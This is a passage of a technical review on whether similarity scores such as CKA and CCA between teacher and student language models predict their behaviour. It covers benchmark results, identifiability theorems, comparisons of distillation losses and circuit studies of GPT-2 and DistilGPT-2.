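Two models with a high similarity score may still give different answers, even after the score is corrected for width and chance. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour separately, and accuracy is a crude measure. If two models each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly but never miss the same one, they disagree on 60% of the set. As Klabunde and colleagues note, equal benchmark results can also hide differences on particular groups of inputs. Comparing individual answers, or the probabilities that the models give to each answer, is more informative.

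### Testing the measures on known cases

Ding and colleagues checked similarity scores against the accuracy of a probe. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a benchmark with six tests and 24 similarity measures, covering networks for text, images and graphs. For text, they fine-tuned BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B to judge the sentiment of film reviews or the logical relation between two sentences, then compared the models' last layers.

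Two of the tests use the models' predictions. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds and computed the similarity of all 45 pairs. They then checked whether less similar pairs also differed more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they gave to each answer.

Three other tests use groups of models that should differ because of how they were trained. In the first, some models learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In the second, the training data contained planted clues to the label, which were more reliable for some groups than for others. In the third, the researchers altered the training data by different amounts for each group. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The last test compares layers within a model, where neighbouring layers should be more similar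 than distant ones.

Some of the measures scored as follows on BERT's first-token vectors for film reviews. The accuracy, output and layer columns show rank correlations. In the other columns, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Random labels | Planted clues | Altered data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
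| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

CKA ranked first across all the language tests. Klabunde and colleagues recommend it for language models, along with distance correlation, a similar measure that uses distances instead of inner products. But CKA ranked eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure ranked first in every test.

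Even the good results are modest. CKA's correlation of 0.48 means it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how much the models' outputs differ. The best of the 24 measures reached 0.56 on this test. CKA was also poor at identifying which models had learned to rely on planted clues, which could matter a great deal on new data. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, yet models that it scored as more alike tended to differ more in their outputs. Success at matching layers, the test that first made CKA popular, is therefore weak evidence that a measure tracks behaviour.

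The prediction tests never compare a large model with a small one, but *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studies small Transformers of different sizes. The researchers trained these models from different random starting weights on an artificial language with nested structure. They followed the models through training and tested them on inputs that required systematic generalisation. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which representation the researchers compared.

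### Similar representations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for the same mismatch in full-sized language models. They tested 14 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems. They took 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday situations (HellaSwag). They recorded each model's answers and its vectors at the last token of the prompt, then computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of models.

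The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Adding two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters left the gap about the same. For a given pair of models, CKA was also higher on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where they agreed (0.906), the opposite of what one would expect if similar representations led to similar answers.

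Usama and Chang suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens. They argue that models spread attention more evenly on hard problems, so each vector comes closer to a plain average of the text, which differs little between models. Attention was more evenly spread on harder problems in the six models they checked, but this is only a correlation.

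The finding also varies by subject. Hard problems had higher CKA than easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 on misconceptions and only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics, the difference was reversed (−0.122). The four differences average 0.02, much less than the overall gap of 0.067. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from different mixes of benchmarks in the hard and easy groups.

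Sample size is another weakness. The study used raw CKA on a few hundred problems, with models thousands of dimensions wide, which inflates the scores. Two unrelated models of width 3,072 would score about 0.94 on 201 problems if their vectors were evenly spread. Centring the vectors, which the paper offers as a partial safeguard, does not remove this inflation. The inflation is also greater for smaller groups of problems. If each model's variance were effectively spread over 20 directions, unrelated models would score 0.41 on 50 problems and 0.13 on 150. If few science problems were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, this effect could help to produce both the main result and its exception.

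Shared neighbours are better evidence, because their chance level is only about 0.02 here. They show the same overall pattern, with an overlap of 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. However, the paper gives exactly these figures for both five and ten neighbours, which is unlikely to be correct.

The study's largest difference is between early and late layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers.

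The drop in similarity may simply reflect the models' different tokenizers, since late layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary. Averaging over layers can also lower the score, because even two identical models score below 1 if the average includes every pair of layers (*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, 2026). Elsewhere, Usama and Chang's paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The drop may be much smaller for a student with its teacher's tokenizer, since models from one family stayed similar up to the last layer in the Latent-MOPD comparison.

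Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from a model's vectors changed 1.5% of the model's answers on the few problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a larger test.

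They infer that models share this information but make little use of it. But the shared signal is weak, and the paper doesn't explain how a probe fitted to one model can work on another with different axes and often a different width. A model can also be right without representing whether it will be right. The test therefore doesn't show whether models use the other information they share.

Models can have similar representations without having similar abilities, and untrained models are the simplest example. With random weights, the models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 after training. They also shared more neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435), although none of the untrained models could solve the problems. As with the untrained networks mentioned earlier, the similarity can come from the inputs alone.

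### Small models and the geometry of prediction

A model's size may also affect how closely its geometry relates to its predictions. A language model scores every token by multiplying its final vector by a matrix called the unembedding. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, posted May 2026) tests whether the distances between vectors at each layer align with the directions that most affect these scores. Its method, Subspace PGA, compares this alignment with the alignment for random sets containing the same number of directions.

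The study covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. At the best intermediate layers, the alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level. But models up to 1,024 dimensions wide gradually lost the alignment in their late layers during training, even while their predictions were still improving, whereas models at least 2,048 wide kept it. In the Pythia family, the narrower models are those with fewer than a billion parameters.

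Xu traced the loss of alignment to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the structure relevant to prediction was still there. CKA gives most weight to dominant directions, so it could rate a small student such as DistilGPT-2, which has a hidden width of 768, as unlike its teacher even if the parts of their representations that determine predictions were similar.

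The result is provisional. In November 2026 Xu replaced the paper with a retitled version that studies only the final vector and leaves earlier layers for future work.

### Which properties of language models share

The linguistic profiles of Jalouzot and colleagues help explain how two models are similar. A profile records how much each of the twelve linguistic features matters to the distances between sentences in a layer. For each pair of sentences, the method lists the differences in these features. For example, the entry for relative-clause type is 0 if the sentences match and 1 if they do not. The predicted distance between the sentences is √(DᵀWD), where D is this list and W is a learned matrix. The diagonal entries of W weight single features, and the other entries weight combinations.

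The researchers compared models of different depth using dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence of layers to fit another. The 43 models ranged from 100 million to 14 billion parameters. Release date and model family predicted differences between profiles better than parameter count, depth or the amount of training text did, and the type of architecture mattered little.

A small model can organise sentences much as a larger one does. In layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, relative-clause type was the most important feature. That layer's closest match in another model family was a layer of Mamba-790M, which is much smaller and is not a Transformer. A layer of Qwen3-4B was the furthest away, although that model is closer to Pythia-6.9B in size and architecture. There may be a lower limit on size, though. The method could not find stable sentence structure in Pythia models of up to 160 million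 parameters, so the researchers excluded them.

They also excluded a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its profile was so irregular that they suspected a corrupted file or failed training. Brown and colleagues had found that a Pythia model of the same size was unlike other Pythia models despite ordinary benchmark results, so a model can have unusual representations and still perform normally in general.

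Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, altered sentences to find out what the agreement between models depends on. They measured model A's distances between ordinary sentences, then model B's distances between the ordinary and altered versions, and correlated the two sets. The correlation should fall if the alteration affects something that the agreement depends on.

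Across 16 models, the correlation fell most when the logical scope of a sentence changed, as between "all the guests didn't leave" and "not all the guests left". Changes in syntax, in who did what to whom, or in the order of a discourse lowered it much less. A high similarity score can therefore depend mostly on a sentence's words and topics. Two models could score high and still respond differently to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

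Wu and Khosla also found that models agreed much less about distances between similar sentences than about distances in general. The rank correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only 0.10 over the closest ones. The difference may be exaggerated, because the second figure includes pairs that are close in either model, and this selection tends to lower the correlation. In the paper's simulation, models with unrelated fine structure scored −0.16. Still, many practical decisions depend on small differences, such as the difference between a harmful request and one that merely resembles it.

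Broad agreement may also be easy to achieve. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of 32 language models with people's judgments of similarity among groups of three words. Even small models' representations could reach human-level agreement.

### What a correlation can show

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) classes CKA, RSA and linear decoding as correlational rather than causal methods. If students with high CKA scores usually agree with their teacher, a developer can still use CKA to make a shortlist without knowing why it works. But this requires the correlation to hold across students. The main results of Usama and Chang compare groups of problems, so they do not show whether the student with the highest score will agree most often with its teacher.

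Differences in student size could also make CKA seem to predict performance even if it adds no information beyond parameter count. This would happen if larger students both resemble the teacher more and perform better. A fair test would compare students of the same size trained on the same text, and would also control for model family and release date.

Even a strong correlation in such a test would not show that the models use the geometry they share. For example, both might represent a text's length in the same way without their answers depending on it. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tested this distinction by removing parts of networks and measuring both how well a linear probe could still read information from the representation and how well the network still performed. Every similarity measure tracked the probe's performance better than the network's. CKA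 and Procrustes distance did better than CCA-based measures on average, but their advantage was smaller when tracking the network's performance.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that models agree more on predictable sentences, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for word frequency and meaning. Seeing many similar sentences in training could produce both the agreement and the predictability, so the correlation does not show that agreement makes sentences easier to predict.

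### Weighting directions by their effect on the output

One reply is that these measures fail to predict behaviour because they include directions that hardly affect it. CKA weights directions by variance, but a researcher could instead weight them by their effect on the output.

The four texts about the football team and the bank show how much this could matter. Suppose a unit change along the tone axis affects the teacher's next word ten times as much as a unit change along the topic axis. Multiplying the teacher's tone coordinate by ten before computing CKA lowers student A's score from 0.994 to 0.09 and raises student B's from 0.110 to 0.996. Student B, which kept only tone, now ranks first, as it should if the aim is to predict the next word.

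The replacement paper, Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives experimental support for this idea. Let δₜ be the change in token t's score when the final vector changes, let pₜ be the token's probability, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The size of the change in all the scores, after subtracting their average, is

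D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)², over all pairs of tokens t and s

For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

F = ½ Σ pₜpₛ (δₜ − δₛ)², over the same pairs

D counts every pair of tokens equally, while F gives almost all the weight to pairs of likely tokens. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising the score of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering the score of "glass" by 0.1 changes their probabilities to about 55% and 45%. Changing the scores of two very unlikely tokens in the same way gives the same D but hardly changes the probabilities.

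Xu studied ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models on 1,024 web documents. Xu took the part of each final vector that lies along the 5% of directions the unembedding amplifies least, and replaced it with that part's average over other documents. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the scores less but changed the predictions several times as much on average. The effect on predictions varied widely, however, and was larger than that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

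The experiment supports the case against CKA only indirectly, because CKA neglects the directions with the least variance, and these are not necessarily the ones that the unembedding amplifies least. Xu also notes that the implications for similarity measures remain untested.

Other work suggests that some parts of the geometry matter more for prediction. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in late layers the angles between vectors increasingly reflect the similarity of the predicted distributions, while the vectors' lengths carry other information. This would favour measures based on cosine similarity in those layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) ranks directions by their local effect on the output and finds that the resulting geometry is shared across models.

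At the last layer, however, a developer who weights every direction exactly by its effect on the output learns little more than by comparing the outputs, which is simpler. Weighting is more useful at earlier layers, but there a direction's effect depends on all the layers that follow, so a researcher has to estimate it by changing the vectors and running the rest of the model. To test the approach directly, a researcher could compute both ordinary and weighted CKA between a teacher and several students of one size at a middle layer, then check which score better predicts the KL divergence between student and teacher on new texts.

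## Theory: what matching outputs guarantees about representations

The studies in the previous section looked for a correlation between similar representations and similar behaviour. This section covers mathematical results on what must be true of a student's vectors if its output probabilities match the teacher's. For the last layer, this is known precisely when the match is exact. When the match is only close, what can be guaranteed depends on how closeness is measured, and a low KL divergence, the usual distillation loss, guarantees very little about the vectors.

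### Exactly equal outputs

The results cover models that turn a text x into a final vector f(x) of width m, hold an output vector g(y) for every token y, and compute

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′

GPT-style models and BERT have this form. The output vectors make up the unembedding matrix, and f includes everything the network does before applying that matrix, so the two models can differ in depth and architecture.

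*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two such models have equal width, give the same probabilities for every text and token, and have vectors that span the space, then f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x, where A is a fixed invertible matrix. This property is called linear identifiability.

A small example shows why this holds. Suppose a teacher of width 2 has three tokens with output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text that praises the football team has the final vector (3, 1), so the tokens' scores are 0, 3 and 1 and their probabilities are about 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114. The logarithms of 0.844/0.042 and 0.114/0.042 are 3 and 1, the coordinates of the final vector, so anyone who knows the output vectors can recover the final vector from the probabilities. Now suppose a student has the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0,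 0.1). It gives the same probabilities only if its final vector for this text is (3, 10). The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the student's second coordinate is always ten times the teacher's.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose a reference token and m other tokens. For each of the m, take the logarithm of its probability divided by the reference token's. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves f(x) · (g(y) − g(reference)).
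2. Put the m differences between output vectors into the columns of a matrix L for the teacher and L′ for the student. Equal probabilities then mean that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every text.
4. Because the teacher's final vectors span all m dimensions, A cannot flatten any of them, and so it is invertible.

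The spanning condition, which the literature calls diversity, requires more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 easily has enough tokens, with 50,257 for 768 dimensions in its smallest version, but an image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions has too few classes.

Exact equality also lets a linear probe transfer from the teacher to the student. If the probe has weights w on the teacher, weights Aᵀw give identical results on the student, because w · Af′(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x). CCA between the two models must equal 1, because it ignores invertible linear maps. CKA can be much lower. The student above multiplies the tone coordinate of all four texts about the team and the bank by ten, and its CKA with the teacher is only 0.20, although the two models' outputs are identical. A low CKA at the last layer is therefore not evidence that two models predict differently.

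Two models can also have a perfect CCA score and still make different predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the second model is made by rotating the first model's final vectors by 45 degrees and its output vectors by 45 degrees in the opposite direction. CCA is 1 for both sets of vectors, but the models choose different labels.

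### Students narrower than their teachers

The original theorem requires models of equal width, but most students are narrower than their teachers. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both this condition and the spanning condition. It starts from the fact that part of the final vector may not affect the outputs. For example, if all the differences between output vectors lie in a plane, moving the final vector at right angles to that plane changes no probability. The model's effective complexity is the number of dimensions that do affect the outputs. Two models with equal outputs must have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map connects the parts of their final vectors that affect the outputs. The remaining parts need not be linearly related.

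A student of width 256 can therefore exactly reproduce a teacher of width 768 only if the teacher's predictions use at most 256 dimensions. Marconato and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. One such property is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

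These theorems compare one learned representation with another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from recovering the real factors behind the data. A student could match its teacher perfectly and reproduce all of the teacher's errors about those factors.

Some evidence suggests that real language models behave roughly as the theory predicts. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models with SVCCA. The last layers correlated much more strongly than any of the three earlier layers they tested. Usama and Chang found lower similarity in late layers, but they used CKA and models with different tokenizers, whereas the GPT-2 models share a vocabulary. The GPT-2 models differ in their outputs and widths, so the result supports the theory without strictly testing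 it.

### Nearly equal outputs

No student matches its teacher exactly. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that their final vectors are nearly linear maps of each other, because unlikely tokens contribute very little to the divergence.

Suppose a teacher gives token B a probability of one in a million, token C one in a trillion, and token A the rest. A student swaps the probabilities of B and C. The KL divergence is only 0.000014, but B's log-probability falls by 13.8 and C's rises by the same amount. The proof above used these log-probabilities to determine the final vector, so the vector also changes substantially. If the student makes such swaps on some texts and not on others, a single matrix generally cannot undo them.

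*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map relates their final vectors. In the paper's construction, the texts' final vectors form clusters, each pointing towards the output vector of one token. The second model has the same output vectors but reassigns them among the tokens, and moves each cluster to match its token's new vector. Both models rank the same token first for every text, but they order the unlikely tokens differently. Lengthening all the output vectors leaves the final vectors unchanged but pushes the top token's probability towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero.

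In a simulation of this construction, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA between the final vectors never rose above 0.001. A corollary extends the result to ordinary training. If every input has one correct label, two models can both reach a loss as close to zero as desired and still have dissimilar representations.

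The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean CCA of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, almost as large as the losses, so the models performed similarly but their outputs were not nearly identical. With only two dimensions, the ten classes also almost have to line up around a circle, where their order can easily vary.

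Their other experiment, on an artificial task, is more encouraging. Networks with wider hidden layers (up to 256 units) learned more similar final vectors than narrower ones did, and the similarity varied less between runs.

### Closeness in scores

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Take the scores (logits) that each model gives to all k tokens for a text, and subtract their mean, since adding a constant to every score changes no probability. Call the results u(x) for the teacher and u′(x) for the student. The squared logit distance is the average over texts of the summed squared differences:

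d² = average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

In the example with tokens B and C, d² is 2 × 13.8², or about 382. For a single text, d² is the quantity D from the discussion of Xu's work.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two models of width m,

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(m μₘ)

Here μₘ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the teacher's scores, which is the smallest variance of those scores along any direction the teacher uses. The proof fits a linear map from the student's final vectors to the teacher's. Any part of the teacher's vectors that the map does not fit produces an error in the scores that no choice of output vectors for the student can remove, so if the error in the scores is small, that part must also be small.

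For a teacher of width 10 with μₘ = 2, a squared distance of 1 guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.95. With μₘ = 0.05 and the same distance, the lower bound is −1, which any student satisfies. The guarantee is therefore weak when the teacher hardly uses one of its dimensions, even if the student matches all the others.

A finer version avoids this problem and allows unequal widths. If μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues for the teacher's scores, now computed without subtracting the average over texts, and ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the canonical correlations, computed in the same way, then

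Σᵢ μᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²) ≤ d²

A student of width m′ has at most m′ correlations above zero, so its squared distance from the teacher is at least the sum of the teacher's eigenvalues after the m′ largest. A developer can compute this minimum from the teacher alone, before training the student. For the four texts about the team and the bank, if the unembedding preserves the lengths of vectors, the eigenvalues are 9 for topic and 1 for tone. The squared distance for a one-dimensional student is therefore at least 1, which the student can reach by keeping only topic. If it keeps only tone, the squared distance is at least 9.

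The logit distance d also limits the error in reproducing a teacher's linear probe on the student. Suppose a linear probe on the teacher gives the probability of each value of a concept, and a matrix C expresses the probe's weights as combinations of the teacher's output vectors. Then some linear probe on the student matches those probabilities to within a KL divergence of ½‖C‖²d², where ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector. The guarantee is strong for concepts closely tied to the choice of token but weak for those that need a large ‖C‖.

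### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the divergence. The reverse requires an extra assumption. If neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ, and τ is less than 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)²/τ) × KL

With k tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/k. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the most favourable value is 1/50,257, which makes the factor about 24 million. Suppose the teacher has width 768 and μₘ = 1. To guarantee a mean CCA of 0.9, d² must be at most 76.8, so the KL divergence must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. This threshold is far too optimistic, because τ equals 1/50,257 only if the model assigns every token the same probability. If the least likely token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³ and the divergence must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹².

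This bound cannot be improved much, because the factor 1/τ is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose there are two outcomes, and one model gives the first a probability of 2τ while the other model gives it τ. Their log probabilities for that outcome differ by log 2 however small τ is, but the KL divergence between the models is at most 2τ log 2. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that the factor remains even with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

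### Distillation with each loss

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) then trained students with both kinds of loss. One group minimised the KL divergence from the teacher. The L2 group minimised d², and the L1 group minimised the sum of absolute differences between scores, which can make training more stable. Three datasets served as tests:

- **Synth** has points on a plane in seven classes arranged along spirals. All models have final vectors of width 2.
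- **CIFAR-100** has photographs in 100 classes. The teacher is a ResNet50 image network and the students are smaller ResNet18 networks, all with final vectors of width 50.
- **SUB** has generated images of birds from 33 species, each with one altered attribute, such as the colour of the crest, out of 33. The final vectors have width 10. The teacher learned both species and attributes, while the students learned only from its species outputs.

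The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each. Attribute accuracy is the share of attributes that a linear probe identifies correctly from the final vectors; guessing would give about 0.03. The dissimilarity in the last column is the square root of the average squared error of f(x) = A f′(x), taken over many choices of the tokens used to construct A. It is zero only if the outputs are equal, and its scale differs between datasets.

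| Dataset and model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth, teacher | 0.999 | – | – | – |
| Synth, KL student | 0.999 | – | 0.580 | 49.5 |
| Synth, L1 student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| Synth, L2 student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100, teacher | 0.540 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, KL student | 0.480 | – | 0.515 | 87.6 |
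| CIFAR-100, L1 student | 0.492 | – | 0.767 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 student | 0.493 | – | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| SUB, teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| SUB, KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 3100 |
| SUB, L1 student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| SUB, L2 student | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

On the bird images, the KL students classified species slightly better than their teacher, yet a probe could hardly find the attributes in their final vectors. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this loss. The students trained on scores kept most of the attribute information, presumably because the teacher's scores for unlikely species also depend on the attribute. They still fell 17 to 20 percentage points short of the teacher despite a mean CCA of 0.99.

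The CIFAR-100 experiment is closer to ordinary distillation because the student is a smaller network than the teacher. There was a gain, but at a mean CCA of 0.77, much of the teacher's final representation remained unmatched.

The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect described by the theorem. On Synth and SUB, the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students had not fully minimised their own loss, so part of their disadvantage may come from slow or difficult optimisation. This hardly matters to a developer choosing a loss, because the KL students' representations were worse whatever the cause. A direct test of the theorem would compare students with equal KL divergences but different logit distances.

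A very small student may have to choose between predicting the likely answers well and preserving what the teacher represents about the unlikely ones. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used a single SUB teacher and varied the students' width from 2 to 10. KL students reached the teacher's accuracy on species at width 3, while students trained on scores needed a width of at least 6. Attribute accuracy rose with width for students trained on scores but stayed poor for KL students at every width.

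### What this means for ordinary distilled language models

None of these distillation experiments used a language model, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results with one. A language model learns from a huge variety of texts, and a token that is negligible after one text is likely after another, so the KL loss constrains the token's output vector on some of them. Students that begin as copies of their teacher's layers, such as DistilGPT-2, also start with vectors related to the teacher's. The high similarity between the last layers of the GPT-2 models suggests that ordinary training can produce much more agreement than the theory guarantees.

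The KL divergence also depends on the temperature in the distillation loss. In the example with tokens B and C, it is 0.000014 at T = 1, about 0.007 at T = 2 and about 0.20 at T = 10. When T is large compared with the spread of the scores, the divergence approaches d²/(2kT²), as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out in 2015, so distillation at a very high temperature is almost the same as matching scores. The KL loss that Nielsen and colleagues define has no temperature, so their results may overstate the problem for developers who use a high one. But developers who store only the teacher's few most likely tokens discard most of the scores that the guarantee depends on.

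Matching every score also has drawbacks. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most are absurd continuations of any given text, and the teacher's scores for them may be partly noise. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a student trained on the logit distance may learn that noise. A student with limited capacity could also fail to match the teacher in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These directions contribute little to d², but Xu found that they matter disproportionately for predictions. Combining the two losses might avoid both problems, but the experiments did not test this.

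The restriction to the last layer is probably the most serious limit for safety researchers, because probes and steering vectors often use middle layers. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. A student could produce exactly the same last-layer vectors as its teacher but compute them in a completely different way.

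## Circuits compared in GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2

In two studies, researchers altered individual components of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 to compare how the models compute their answers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested whether DistilGPT-2 can pick the right name in a sentence and compare years. Haskins and Adams, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, mainly studied how the two models continue a sequence of numbers.

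GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 are convenient to compare because they share a width and a tokenizer and differ mainly in depth (twelve layers and six, respectively). Hugging Face trained the student on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Its model page, *DistilGPT2*, describes the procedure as similar to DistilBERT's, which initializes the student with some of the teacher's layers.

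DistilGPT-2 is a clearly weaker language model than its teacher. Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, is lower for better models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured perplexities of 11.5 for GPT-2 and 17.6 for DistilGPT-2 on short stories, and 33.0 and 49.3 on Wikipedia text. Comparing these two models therefore cannot show what happens inside a student whose outputs closely match its teacher's.

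### Finding the parts that matter

Each layer of these models contains twelve attention heads and one small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GPT-2 has 144 heads in total, and DistilGPT-2 has 72. An attention head gives a weight to every token so far and passes on information from the tokens with high weights. An MLP works on one token at a time. Every head and MLP adds its output to the token's vector, so researchers can alter one of them without altering the others. Head 9.1 is head 1 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

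Activation patching tests whether a component carries the information that an answer depends on:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs just enough that the original answer no longer follows.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the original answer returns: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

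A score of 1 means this component alone restores the answer, and 0 means it makes no difference. In ablation, the researcher instead runs the clean prompt, overwrites one component with its average output on corrupted prompts, and measures how far performance falls. A circuit is the small set of components that these tests identify for a task.

Performance here usually means the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. A difference of x makes the right answer eˣ times as likely as the wrong one, so a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. A negative difference means the wrong answer is more likely.

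### Choosing a name and comparing years

A typical prompt for the name task is "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", and the right continuation is "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2's circuit for this task in 2022 and found 26 heads that work in stages. Early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to reduce the weight that later heads give to "Tom". Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, give most weight to the remaining name and raise its score. The corrupted prompts use three different names, so no name repeats.

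In the year task, the prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is correct. In the circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, heads in layers 0 and 1 pass on the digits of the first year. Heads in layers 9 to 11 bring this information to the end of the prompt, where it raises the probability of later years.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran 1,000 prompts of each kind through both models.

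| Result | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names: right answers | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Years: right answers | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years: total probability of later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The student does worse than a coin toss on names, so it must systematically prefer the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favours whichever name has occurred more often, which in these prompts is always the wrong one. The student scores 0.750 on years, which is 87.7% of the teacher's 0.855. This percentage slightly overstates how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps, because it uses zero as the baseline, and even a model that ignored the first year would put some probability on later ones.

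The geometric comparison did not reveal this contrast. With layers matched by relative depth, debiased CKA on 1,000 stories was 0.9998 at the first layer, 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 at the last layer, and averaged 0.921. With layers matched by number instead, CKA between student layer 5 and teacher layer 5 was 0.314. The average of 0.921 would give a developer no reason to suspect that the student gets two out of three names wrong.

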